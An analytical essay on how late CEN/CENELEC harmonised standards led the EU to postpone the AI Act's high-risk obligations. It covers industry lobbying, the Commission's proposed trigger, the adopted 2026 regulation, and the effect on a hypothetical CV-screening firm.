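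Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, which regards the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC as their own affair. But the Commission has some leverage through its requests to them. The June 2025 request already requires them to report every six months, including on how they have involved small firms and civil society, and the Commission could ask for more openness in its next request.

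## Industry's complaint and the postponed deadlines

Companies were already asking for later deadlines before CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 delivery date. In May 2025 Bitkom, a German association of more than 2,200 digital companies, complained in *Wettbewerbsfähige AI-Act-Normen schaffen* ("Creating competitive AI Act standards") that the drafting was too slow to produce usable standards in time. It asked the Commission to extend the deadlines for both Annex III and Annex I systems by at least 24 months.

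Bitkom also considered the drafts too detailed. It wanted JTC 21 to run fewer projects and to build on international standards that companies already use, such as ISO 9001 for quality management, under which 1.25 million sites worldwide hold certificates. That could spare many companies a second management system. But Bitkom also listed ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission had judged unsuitable. Less detailed standards would also give companies less certainty, their main reason for wanting standards.

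ZVEI, the association of Germany's electrical and digital industry, proposed a different remedy in July 2025 in *Potenzial Industrieller KI entfesseln, Doppelregulierung abbauen* ("Unleash the potential of industrial AI, reduce double regulation"). It asked legislators to tie the deadlines to the publication of the standards and called 24 months from publication realistic. It pointed out that market surveillance authorities and assessment bodies were also waiting for the standards. ZVEI also reported that 65% of companies did not yet know how they would implement the Act, but did not say how many it had asked or whether the missing standards were the reason.

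A group of more than 110 companies asked for a "two-year clock-stop" to give companies time to comply and to allow "further simplification of the new rules" (Euronews, *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*, 2025). Late standards are a good argument for more time, but not for changing the rules. ZVEI also wanted more than a delay and asked the EU to remove products already covered by product safety law from the Act altogether.

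A Dutch regulator shared industry's worry about the timetable. In December 2024 Sven Stevenson, who directs the supervision of algorithms at the Dutch data protection authority, called standards "a way to create certainty for companies" and said the work had to speed up, according to Kroet, in *Time's running out on AI standardisation process, Dutch watchdog warns*. He did not ask for later deadlines, however, and his authority, which expected to help enforce the Act, had no commercial interest in a delay.

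### The timetable for a firm that sells CV-screening software

A small firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, has a high-risk product because hiring is an Annex III use. The firm can assess its own product, since biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that may need an outside assessment body. Among other things, it has to examine its data for bias, test the software's accuracy and make sure that a recruiter can overrule the ranking. The table shows how much time it would have to do this once the standards are available.

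| Timetable | Standards due | High-risk duties start | Time to apply the standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request of 2023 | 30 April 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 15 months |
| New request of June 2025 | 31 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 11 months |
| Late standards, original deadline | October to December 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None: the duties start two to five months before the standards arrive |
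| Late standards, new deadline | October to December 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 11 to 14 months |

If the standards arrive at the end of December 2026, the postponement will give firms roughly as much time between the standards and the deadline as the June 2025 request did. The standards would be 16 months later than that request required, and the EU moved the deadline for Annex III systems by 16 months. Firms would still have less than the 15 months that the original request would have left, and about half the time that ZVEI called realistic.

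Even 11 to 14 months is optimistic, because the firm can claim the presumption of conformity only after the Commission has cited a standard. Citation took more than ten weeks for EN 18286, and a similar wait would leave the firm about nine to eleven months. The firm would lose another month for every month that the standards slip beyond 2026.

In law, the firm could comply without standards because, as the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier had pointed out, they are voluntary. Their absence does not change the firm's assessment procedure either.

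To test for bias, the firm could compare how often its software shortlists men and women, or how often it rejects qualified applicants of each sex. A product can pass one test and fail the other. The firm would have to choose a test, decide how large a gap is acceptable and defend both choices to a national authority. It can comply this way, but it may have to pay for the work again if a later standard requires a different test.

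There is some evidence on the cost, though it comes from an interested party. The German AI Association (2026), which represents more than 580 small companies, start-ups and entrepreneurs, cites an interview study in which a mid-sized industrial AI company described spending "enormous resources in personnel and external consultancy". A small legal technology company counted about a thousand pages of applicable regulatory material. These complaints are about regulation in general. Standards would not remove that burden, and they would add to the material companies have to read.

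Guidelines could give the firm part of what it is missing. In a presentation to member states on 15 December 2025, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), the European Commission promised guidelines for the areas where the standards were furthest behind. It called them a "transitional instrument" and aimed to publish them well before 2 December 2027. If the guidelines named a suitable bias test and explained how to judge the result, the firm could design its product around them.

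But the firm might have to switch methods once the standard arrived, and until then it would lack the presumption of conformity. Sufficiently detailed guidelines can therefore replace a standard's technical instructions, but not its legal protection. They may also be late, as the guidelines on classification were.

### How the Commission came to propose a postponement

The Commission at first resisted the calls for a pause. On 22 September 2025, Yvo Volman told Parliament's civil liberties committee that there would be no overall moratorium and that the first priority was to implement the rules well and help industry understand them. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had suggested a pause the week before.

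Member states were already discussing the question. In a note dated the day after Volman's appearance, the Danish presidency of the Council confirmed that the standards were late and asked governments whether this could justify a pause, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*.

On 19 November, eight weeks after Volman spoke, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing the high-risk rules. This did not strictly contradict him, because the bans and the rules for general-purpose AI models already applied and the Commission did not suspend them. But the high-risk rules are the most demanding part of the Act, and for a company that makes only high-risk systems, postponing them would have almost the same effect as a pause.

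In January 2026, Renate Nikolay told the same committee that the standards were not ready and that the Commission wanted the extra time "to work on either guidelines or specification or standards". She described all three as ways to provide legal certainty. IAPP called her statement a reversal in tone from the previous summer. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, cited the Commission's own delays in asking policymakers to give companies "the same breathing room they have afforded themselves".

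Late standards were a real reason for the postponement, but probably not the only one. The recitals of the final law, which set out its reasons, also cite member states' delays in setting up enforcement authorities. Some EU lawmakers suspected that large technology companies had influenced the proposal, and noted that it followed months of pressure from the US government. In August 2025 President Trump had threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules hurt American companies. This doesn't prove that the pressure changed the Commission's mind, and the missing standards would have made the August 2026 deadline hard to defend in any case.

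### The proposed trigger

The Commission proposed tying the start of the duties to its own decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. Under its version of Article 113, the duties would start six months after that decision for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for Annex I systems. If no decision came in time, they would start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. A decision on Annex III systems would therefore make a difference only if it came before 2 June 2027.

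The Commission told member states that common specifications and its own guidelines could count as adequate measures, as well as harmonised standards. The law firm William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) therefore described the trigger too narrowly, as a decision that "adequate harmonised standards are in place". But the firm sensibly advised companies to keep preparing, since nobody knew when the decision would come or whether the Omnibus would pass.

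If the Commission had published guidelines and adopted its decision on 1 September 2026, the CV-screening firm's duties would have started on 1 March 2027, nine months before the final date and possibly before any standard on accuracy or bias had been cited. The firm would have had six months to turn the guidelines into tests, documents and product changes.

The Commission defended the trigger as a lesson from the original timetable, which had set a date without knowing whether the supporting documents would be ready. It argued that the final dates made the system predictable and that it would only confirm that enough support was available. But the Commission would have written the guidelines itself and then judged whether they were adequate, which in practice would have given it much control over the starting date.

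In March 2026, the German AI Association objected that companies "cannot plan around a Commission decision" whose timing is left to the Commission. It asked that the two final dates be the only dates and that the Commission be required to publish the standards before them. It also wanted the dates to move automatically if the standards were late again.

The objection is sound, but the remedy has problems. The deadline would not be fixed if it moved whenever the standards were late, and companies would have to guess when JTC 21 would finish instead of when the Commission would decide. The Commission also cannot guarantee the standards, because CEN and CENELEC write them. ZVEI's proposal to count 24 months from publication would leave the date uncertain too until the standards were published, but it would give companies two years' notice.

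### The law as adopted

The legislators had turned against the trigger before the German AI Association published its statement. A Council compromise text dated 23 January 2026 and a draft report by Parliament's lead committees dated 5 February both proposed fixed dates, according to Roccia in *A view from Brussels*. She described the timetable at that point as "very clunky and uncertain" for developers, their customers and regulators. She also said that a fixed date would give the standards bodies a firm target, though opinions differed on whether this would help.

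Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, Parliament passed the law on 16 June and the Council adopted it on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, only six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply, though companies that had kept preparing for August could be fairly sure of the new date from May.

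The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) dropped the trigger. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems, regardless of what support is available by then. Bitkom had asked for at least 24 more months for both groups, but Annex III systems got 16 and Annex I systems got 12.

The German AI Association got its fixed dates but not the automatic extension. Under a recital, the Commission should have supporting measures in place "in due time", but recitals do not create legal duties by themselves. The Commission must publish guidelines on how the Act fits with the product safety laws in Annex I by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale by 2 September 2027. If the monitoring guidance is published on that deadline, the CV-screening firm will have three months to use it before its duties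 start in December 2027. Those duties will start even if the remaining standards are still missing, unless the legislators change the Act again.

Besides postponing deadlines, the law moves machinery to the part of Annex I where the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The Commission is to write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. For other products, such as medical devices, the Commission can limit duties that duplicate existing law. These changes partly meet ZVEI's demand to take regulated products out of the Act. The German AI Association had opposed moving products this way because it feared small AI companies would face separate approval procedures in each sector.

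### The case against delay

Civil society groups opposed the postponement because the high-risk rules protect people whom AI systems might treat unfairly. Machine Herald (2026), a news site that is a weak source because its articles are AI-written, reports that 127 civil society organisations, trade unions and public interest groups urged the Commission to abandon the Omnibus. It also reports that Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, warned that a person denied a loan by a biased model might never learn of the decision and would have no recourse.

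"No recourse" goes too far, since data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply. But the concern has a basis in Article 86 of the Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems. The European Commission told member states that this article would have no practical effect during the postponement, because no system would legally count as high-risk yet. A job applicant rejected by CV-screening software in early 2027 therefore cannot use Article 86 to get an explanation. The Commission also describes the protection under existing law as "insufficient" on its page about the Act.

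The delay also lets more products avoid the rules for good. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Once a firm has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same type and model. The postponement gives companies sixteen more months to bring Annex III products to market on these terms. If the CV-screening firm launches in November 2027, it could sell the unchanged software to private employers indefinitely, while systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Most software changes often, so many products may lose the exemption quickly, depending on which changes the authorities consider significant.

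Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the Act and later interviewed Sioli for CSIS, objected that the proposal created new uncertainty because companies did not know which deadline would apply while the legislators negotiated. She also told IAPP that the Commission appeared to be working on the Omnibus instead of the guidelines that the law already required. The uncertainty about the deadline ended in July 2026. Her point about the guidelines still applies, because a later deadline helps companies only if the Commission and the standards bodies use the extra time to finish their work.

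Michael McNamara, the Irish member of the European Parliament who steered the Omnibus through negotiations, rejected the wider claim that regulation holds back European AI. Speaking in Dublin on 3 June 2026, he said that Europe's problems were "about compute, capital and energy", as Bracy reports. He said Europe has roughly 5% of the world's computing capacity, and its start-ups still move abroad because they find so little funding at home. His argument is a good reply to those who expect deregulation to make Europe competitive, but it does not address the narrower complaint of the CV-screening firm, which would need to know how to test its product even if capital and electricity were plentiful.

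The postponement also disappointed critics who think the Act demands too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has mainly gained time for itself. She objects to the requirements for high-risk systems, most of which the Omnibus leaves in place for Annex III systems such as recruitment tools. "Cosmetic" understates the change for machinery makers, but it is fair for the CV-screening firm, which has sixteen more months to meet much the same requirements.
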